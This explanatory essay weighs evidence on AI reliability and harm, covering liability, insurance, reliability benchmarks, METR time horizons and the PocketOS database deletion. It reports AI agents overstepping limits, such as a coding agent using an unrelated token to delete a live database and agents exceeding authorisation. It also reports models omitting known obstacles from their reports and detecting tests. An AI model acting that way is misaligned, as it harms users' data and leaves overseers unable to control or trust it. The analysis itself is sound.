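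The post's evidence is a list of embarrassing incidents. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed the signal for which answers people preferred, so training pushed a model towards the most sexually explicit text it could produce. The team was asleep and didn't notice until the training run was over. Such incidents show that leading companies make basic mistakes, but not how those companies would respond to a serious warning, and anyone looking for stupid mistakes could find some in any industry. MiDAS is better evidence about responses to warnings, because the program kept sending the agency's letters for almost two years even though they were coming back undelivered.

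Commenters on the post disagreed about how bad such a disaster could be. One thought that an AI without superintelligence was much less likely to kill everyone. In this commenter's view, a more likely result was damage bad enough to stop AI research, such as an internet so full of scams and faulty code that people went back to paper. Another hoped for a near miss that would frighten organisations into being more careful. The post still accepts the classical argument. It says that the threat from superintelligence is "super real" and will kill people who survive the incompetent phase.

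### What AI adds to access

If access explains so much of the harm, AI might seem to add nothing special. The idiot with the nuclear codes is a human being, and MiDAS could have been a rule book that clerks followed by hand. People also make plenty of bad decisions without a program. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's decisions in the cases they heard, although the agency had stopped its automatic fraud findings before that year began. Bundy accepted that any buggy computer system can be dangerous in a critical setting.

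But access is only one part of the expected harm. AI can also change how many actions a system takes and how many of its errors people catch.

The Michigan case shows how access can increase the number of actions taken. The agency already had the legal power to penalise people for fraud before MiDAS, but its staff were reluctant to use it. The program operated without that restraint and could issue findings overnight, so the same authority produced far more accusations. Ordinary software can also act quickly, but language models extend the effect to work that used to require a person who could read and write, such as composing the fraud emails that worried Europol.

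Language models can also make errors harder to catch. Fluent writing usually suggests that the writer knew the subject, but a model can produce it whether or not the content is true. It is unclear how much fluency adds to the problem, since the officials in Idaho deferred to an algorithm that produced neither fluent prose nor any explanation of its results.

The clearest difference is that a language model's behaviour is open-ended, which Bundy gave as a reason why AI systems are hard to verify. People can find out what a fixed program will do with the access they give it, but they often have to guess what an agent will do. With MiDAS, a lawyer could eventually list the exact answers that led to a finding of fraud, and the agency could have read the same rules before it switched the program on. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that makes its own plans, so the people at PocketOS could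 not have looked up in advance what their agent would do about a login problem.

The objection is still right that removing access works as a remedy. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings by turning off one function, but not until four months after claimants sued.

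## The view that ordinary safeguards can contain the harm

Some researchers accept that unreliable AI systems do harm, but think that companies, courts, insurers and regulators can keep the harm from growing out of control. Suing a state agency until it switches off a faulty program is slow, but people have brought other harmful technologies under control in much the same way, and these researchers expect the same of AI.

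The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability paper described earlier, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many points at which people can step in. They still expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, and compare it to electricity.

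Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Marcus. They think what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence, and this is close to his premise about access. But Marcus thinks companies are giving AI access recklessly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to require a system to succeed at minor tasks first, and want regulation to deal with the rest.

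Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting the power of a very capable system. Many who accept the classical argument doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they work on giving it good goals instead.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. A speculative risk can still deserve precautions, as the asteroid would have if those measurements had raised the chance of impact. But they object to particular precautions, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies. This might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is normal technology, it would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

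### Waiting until a system works

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, organisations are slow to adopt complex AI where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop, partly because companies had to make each round of road testing safe before they could expand it.

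They use the same reasoning against the story of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Bostrom's treacherous turn is meant to answer this, because a clever enough system would behave well on the small errands. But their argument is fairly convincing for a system that is merely clumsy, provided that the early tests resemble the later job.

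Ordinary safeguards sometimes fail to contain the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that was supposed to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The example shows why caution is sensible, but hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness became clear. Preferring old, simple techniques doesn't guarantee safety either, since MiDAS was very simple software.

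People disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

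Hours of use are a reasonable guide to economic effects but a poor one to accidents, because a company can give an agent an access key with broad permissions on its first day. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about crime: an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A careless employee can too.

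### Learning from failures

When a system fails, people can learn from it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a more recent example in the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and he thinks the profession learned to check.

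Lawyers learned quickly partly because their filings are read by a judge and by an opposing lawyer who is paid to find mistakes. Most documents don't get that scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that learning depends on tracing harm to its cause, and contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually work out whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

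Even in transport, the mistake may happen long before anyone can see it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists several crashes caused by faulty software, including one in March 2023 in which a robotaxi hit the back of a bus. Programmers had made the errors instead of drivers, and those errors could stay hidden until a situation triggered them.

Outsiders also can't learn from failures that companies don't report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two earlier incidents, involving the software library RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June, became known only after the attack. The institute cites them as examples of the risk of under-reporting and warns that the EU's reporting duty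 has important limitations.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Courts can make a company pay for its system's mistakes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a small, clear example. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights on Air Canada's website after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline didn't allow this.

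The chatbot had included a link to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which contradicted its advice, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. The tribunal still decided for Moffatt. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* sets out the reasoning:

1. Moffatt was a customer, so Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take care that what it said was accurate.
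2. This duty covered the chatbot as well as the ordinary pages of the website.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. It therefore owed Moffatt the difference between the ordinary fare and the bereavement fare.

Khan (2024), in *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, describes how the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's misinformation. Its other defences failed too. The tribunal held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another (Business Law Today). Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract without submitting a copy (Foster & Company, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). It had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

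The tribunal decided Moffatt v. Air Canada without needing new law for AI. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier ones about pre-programmed tools. But it's a weak precedent. The tribunal is not a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow lawyers that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. McMillan adds that it's unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

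Legal scholars are fairly optimistic that existing law can cope with harder cases. Herbosch (2025) thinks in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts liability law less than people assume. Lior (2024) says in *Holding AI Accountable* that the law of negligence and related wrongs has always adapted to new technology. But she identifies opacity as the main challenge, because neither users nor programmers can see how a system reached its decision. Moffatt didn't face this problem, because the chatbot's statement was plainly false and nobody had to explain why the chatbot had made it.

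### When liability is too weak

Moffatt also discovered the mistake, knew whom to blame, and was willing to wait 15 months for a few hundred dollars. Many people would have given up, and this weakens the incentive. A company that cares only about its own costs will fix a fault if

*cost of the fix < total harm × share of the harm that the company has to pay for*

Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, costing them $650 each, and the company could prevent this for $200,000. The total harm is $650,000, so the fix is well worth making. But if only one customer in 20 makes a successful claim, the company pays $32,500 a year and saves money by leaving the chatbot alone. It would need to pay for at least 31% of the harm before the fix paid for itself within a year. (These numbers are invented.)

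Strangers may find it harder than customers to recover their losses, since Air Canada's duty to Moffatt came from their commercial relationship. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a firm worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage pays for at most 2% of it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a similar kind, its developer should also be liable for having risked a disaster too large to pay for. This would work only if smaller harms came before the disaster.

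Courts also have to decide whether the developer of an AI system or the business operating it is liable when the system hallucinates. De Chiara, Manna and Singh modeled this choice mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026) and found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. An airline can check its chatbot's answers against its own policies, but a small business may have no practical way to check an agent's work.

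If courts treated AI like other software, they might do little to limit the harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that software has mostly escaped the liability rules that apply to the rest of the American economy. The essay predicts that this will change and warns that liability could halt the industry's growth.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) gives the example of car insurers, who offer advice on safe driving and discounts to people who follow it. AI insurers could likewise charge less to companies that meet safety standards, and small firms could buy cover for risks they couldn't afford to carry alone.

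To set a fair price, an insurer needs to know roughly how often accidents happen and how much they cost, which is hard to learn if companies conceal them. It also needs to avoid having all its customers claim at once. If it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI, it can expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and one fault hits them together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer could easily go bankrupt in the second.

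An insurer can refuse to cover a risk like this. Companies would then bear their own losses, which might make them more careful. But no insurer would check their precautions, and their victims could recover only what the companies could pay.

### Standards and competition

Aviation shows how much regulators can do. According to Lawfare, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves each new type of aircraft, and other American rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators have held AI in aviation to the existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use.

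Narayanan and Kapoor list aviation among the industries, along with steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies once competed by neglecting safety. Companies could do this because other people bore the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from AI is the self-driving car industry, where they think safety helped to cause success, though they have only a handful of examples. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Waymo now wants strict standards for the whole industry, which would favour it because of its long head start, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

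Cruise needed a licence that regulators could take away. A software company generally doesn't need one to run an agent on its servers, so competition might have more effect there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2024 that companies might have to cut back on human checks or lose out to rivals that did.

Lee answers them in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. Organisations already delegate work to people who might be careless or dishonest, and they manage the risk by limiting what each person can access and reviewing important plans before anyone carries them out. He thinks both methods will work on agents. Banks and hospitals could already move faster by dropping some of their reviews, but they don't, because the harm from a serious mistake would outweigh the gain. Big decisions also usually take a long time to carry out.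 If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and builders need a year to construct it, a month spent reviewing the design adds relatively little to the total time.

This argument is persuasive about factories, but a software agent can carry out a plan as quickly as it makes it, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. Lee expects companies to choose the level of care that suits them, so a video game start-up might skip reviews that a hospital would insist on. But PocketOS's records presumably mattered to the car rental firms that used its software, and those firms had no say in how carefully PocketOS supervised its agent.

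Another objection came from a reader commenting on Understanding AI, who said that nobody wants a bodyguard who waits for approval, particularly if the attacker's AI doesn't wait. Lee agreed that combat was one of the harder cases. He expected armies to automate some decisions with bad results, though he thought generals would keep control of strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Another reader raised the classic objection that isolating an AI works only if it isn't capable enough to break out. Lee doesn't expect superintelligence, so he and this reader disagree about what kind of system people will have to control.

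### How the safeguards fare in practice

All these safeguards work better when people can see the harm, know who is responsible for it, can make the deployer pay for it, and have time to adjust. The cases so far differ a lot on these points.

| | Could people see the harm? | Was it clear who was responsible? | Did the deployer bear the loss? | Was there time to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Yes, when staff refused the lower fare | Yes | Yes, after the tribunal's decision | Yes |
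| PocketOS's agent | Yes, very quickly | Less so, since several companies' products were involved | At least in part | Not before the deletion finished |
| MiDAS | Often not, because notices went astray | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, but the agency kept going for 22 months |
| Social media algorithms | Researchers disagree | Hard to establish | Mostly not | Yes, but regulators were slow |

The Air Canada case best supports ordinary safeguards, but it also involved by far the least harm. MiDAS poses a different problem for this view, because a public agency deployed it, and public agencies are supposed to restrain other deployers.

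Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss by misbehaving. The company behind it might eventually go out of business, but that would be little comfort. They accept that this could happen and propose preventing any one company from becoming so dominant. That would help with correlated errors only if the competing products didn't all run on the same few models.

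Narayanan and Kapoor's broader policy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. It would include paying experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids. In their 2026 essay, they admit that this requires governments to be good at ordinary policymaking, and that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They had not yet seen the US federal government take concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate supported, such as transparency and auditing.

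They call their position "as much a prescription as a prediction". Incidents like the one at PocketOS don't undermine the prescription, since they arguably show what happens when a company neglects ordinary precautions. But such incidents are evidence against the prediction that companies will mostly take those precautions.

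## Whether more capable models are more reliable

Neglected precautions would matter less if AI systems made fewer mistakes. The harm that Marcus describes will be temporary if systems become more reliable as they become more capable. But if reliability lags behind, companies will keep finding new uses for systems that still fail, and exposure to those failures will grow.

Marcus thinks language models are unreliable by nature, so he would expect new ones to keep making serious mistakes even as they pass harder tests. On Bostrom's account, accidents become less common as systems get smarter, at least until one is powerful enough to turn on people, so a good safety record offers little reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliability as something companies have to work on separately from capability, as they did with self-driving cars. They also expect most organisations to wait for reliable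 systems before adopting them, in which case slow progress would mainly delay adoption.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, including Narayanan and Kapoor, measured whether more capable models are more reliable. They split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

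The Princeton team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

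Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked agents how confident they were in their answers. Another language model then checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. These tests produced twelve metrics.

| Part of reliability | What the metrics cover | Newer models compared with older ones |
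|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Coping with faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models already coped well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
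| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how bad the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what most people mean by reliability. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the results and 0.25 is its largest possible value. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

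Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times, and each succeeds in 15 of its 25 runs. The first solves three of the tasks every time and never solves the other two, so its consistency score is 1 on every task. The second solves each task three times out of five, so its success rate *p* on each task is 0.6 and its consistency score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The agents are equally accurate, but a manager could safely give tasks only to the first, and only the three it always solves.

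The formula can also give an agent a lower score when it improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, though most users would welcome the change. Rabanser and colleagues noticed that some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they consistently failed them. Models can therefore improve even when their consistency scores stay flat.

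Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with even odds should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes they all agree by chance.

### A mixed result

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, which is more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

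Other parts of reliability improved. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident, and recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, came much closer to this than older ones. The newest models also broke far fewer of the airline's rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The fall in violations matters most for harm, but it didn't raise the overall reliability score because the team excluded safety from that score. Someone who read only that reliability had barely improved would therefore miss the paper's most encouraging result.

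Better calibration doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to check. An agent that claims 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To help users find errors, an agent needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the paper calls discrimination. Discrimination didn't noticeably improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the latest models. People might reasonably trust such models more without getting any better at catching their mistakes.

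The study has several other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The team ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and has not yet tested popular products such as Claude Code. GPT-4o, the model that judged rule violations, can make mistakes. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, which may have made them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the most capable.

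### Whether enough competence would settle it

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs to be studied separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was right every time would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider this practically irrelevant. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

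The objection is somewhat stronger than this reply suggests, because high accuracy requires high outcome consistency even when accuracy is below 100%. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. For a job that never changes, such as renumbering pages, a sufficiently accurate agent will also be consistent, however the benchmarks change.

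People usually give a more capable model harder tasks, where its success rate may be no higher than the old model's was on easier ones. High accuracy also doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are.

### Why long tasks fail

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, then

*chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)*

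An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. It has an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task and a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step one. If its developers cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, it would finish the 100-step task about 90% of the time. When a model seems more competent at long tasks, part of the improvement may therefore be that it makes fewer errors at each step.

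This is too pessimistic about agents that notice and fix their errors, and too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), to try to explain results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

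Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success would then decline in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

*chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)*

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that the half-life is also the median time an agent has left before it fails, measured from any point in a task. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing is just as likely to survive the next hour as it was to survive the first.

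The formula gives 0.8 when *t* is about 0.32 times *h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 80% horizon would take about 11 months to reach the length of today's 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would take about three and a half years. Under these assumptions, reliability follows capability after a delay, which could be long for work that needs to be nearly perfect.

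METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly supports this. The 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days. Models therefore became more reliable at tasks of any given length, which is good evidence that competence and reliability are related. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a bigger gap than Ord's model predicts. METR had too few tasks to confidently measure very high success rates, such as 95%.

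### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio is about 0.09, whereas Ord's model predicts 0.32. A company that knew only the 50% figure might not have expected Opus 4.5 to fail about one in five half-hour tasks.

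In 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one more number to the model, called *k*:

*chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)*

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure seems to fall as the task goes on, so an agent is most likely to go wrong early. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for humans was about 0.37. The table gives calculated predictions from both versions for a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

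| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's measurement | 27 minutes | None |

Hamilton's version is more accurate but still too optimistic. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord said he was "pretty puzzled" and suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy.

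The bigger problem is the last column, because the 99% horizon depends heavily on the type of curve used. Ord reports that the type METR fits to its results gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. METR's type fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task AI can do with 99% reliability, which much useful work requires. So a time horizon of several hours is very little help in judging whether a company can leave an agent alone with its records.

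### One curve, several explanations

Hamilton and Ord take the curve to mean that agents become safer as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that differences between tasks can also produce this curve.

Opus 4.5's figures show how this works. Suppose that 60% of tasks, whatever their length, suit the model well and it has a half-life of 18 hours on them, while the other 40% suit it badly and its half-life is 29 minutes. The risk of failure never changes during any task. Yet the model would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, just as METR measured. (The split is invented to match METR's numbers, and many others would do so too.)

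These explanations have different consequences for users. If an agent fails mainly on certain kinds of task, they can learn which tasks not to give it. If the risk of failure rises as it works, they can stop it at intervals and check what it has done. If the risk is constant, dividing a long job into short ones helps only when somebody checks the work between them.

Running the same task several times can help tell these cases apart, because an agent suited to some tasks and not others will tend to get the same result each time. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

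Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that a task has to be about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter for a model to have an even chance of succeeding in all of four runs than in a single run. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the model, it would need an 84% chance of success on each run, and METR's results suggest that this would require tasks more than four times shorter. So the failures do seem to be concentrated in particular tasks.

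This result is more encouraging than the poor consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. The two may be compatible, because METR's tasks vary widely in length, so a given model will find many of them far too easy or far too hard. Agents probably behave least consistently on tasks near the limit of their ability, which are the tasks people are most tempted to start giving them.

Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no good evidence that risk falls during a task. For the five most capable models in the older of two datasets, it suggested that risk rises. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer dataset it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even if the result is right, it might only mean that difficulty increases faster with task length for AI than for people. The work is a single-author preprint, and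 Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though he checked the proofs himself.

### Evidence from late 2026

Tests may also overstate how reliable AI is in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real internal tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. On METR's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at the same success rate.

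Some of this gap comes from how the lengths are measured. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that this can't fully explain the gap, which is now about 33 times for OpenAI's work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

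His comparison supports Marcus more than any of the benchmark results do, but staff decide what to ask of an AI and may give it harder work as it improves. The success rate on 16-minute tasks could then stay flat while the models got better. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, which makes them a fairer measure of progress, if a less realistic one. They may not stay useful for long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

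The most dramatic improvement comes from OpenAI's own testing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. (Whether going out of bounds like this is a mistake or the pursuit of a wrong goal is a separate question.)

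If the figures are right, a serious kind of failure became much rarer within one generation of models. But OpenAI knew which failure it wanted to prevent, and success on a test inspired by one incident is weak evidence that the models will avoid other kinds of failure.

The next generation was not clearly better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, quotes the company as saying that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An agent that omits known problems from its reports makes its errors harder to catch, so it could do more harm than its predecessor even if it makes just as many mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

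### What would settle the point

The best evidence would come from running the same tasks many times on each new model. Researchers would first need to check the tasks for errors, since a benchmark with as many as the original τ-bench can't distinguish 95% reliability from 99%. They could also set the same task at several lengths, as Zhao suggests, to find out whether the risk of failure changes as an agent works. The scaffold and permissions would have to stay the same, or nobody could tell whether the model or its setup had improved.

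Researchers should count severe failures, such as deleting records or spending money without approval, separately from ordinary ones. A model that fails half as often as another is more reliable on average, but it is more dangerous to deploy if it does irreversible damage twice as often.

Measuring the rate of rare failures takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent does severe damage in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a single case. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. The Princeton team ran 26 airline tasks five times each, or 130 runs per model, so even if a model had done no severe damage in any of them, its true rate could still have been about 2%.

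With results like these for several generations of models, researchers could compare how fast severe failures are declining with how fast people are giving agents consequential work.

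## Whether people give broad permissions to systems known to err

Marcus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how careful organisations are when they give AI systems access. The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit either view well, because nobody at the company knew how much access its agent had.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account is by the firm's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published the next day. On Friday 24 April 2026, the firm's coding agent, Cursor, was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. By Crane's account, this is what happened:

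1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its credentials. Instead of asking anyone about it, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the firm's cloud provider, Railway.
2. To do this it needed an access token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
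3. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live customer database.
4. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

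News reports disagree about whether PocketOS got its data back, mainly because they came out at different times. The Indian Express described a partial restoration with large gaps, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Both reports match what Crane knew at first. Railway then recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer got everything back. So the harm to PocketOS and its customers was a terrible weekend rather than the permanent loss of three months of records.

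The recovery was possible because Railway had copies that Crane couldn't see. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers could schedule daily, weekly or monthly copies of a volume, but deleting the volume removed these copies from Crane's view. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab says it does this even for customers who haven't set up backups.

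The PocketOS incident might have ended worse if the agent had erased data from inside the database instead of deleting the whole volume. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had accidentally done this asked for the same recovery. Someone replied that the situation was very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot when a whole volume is deleted, as it was in the PocketOS case.

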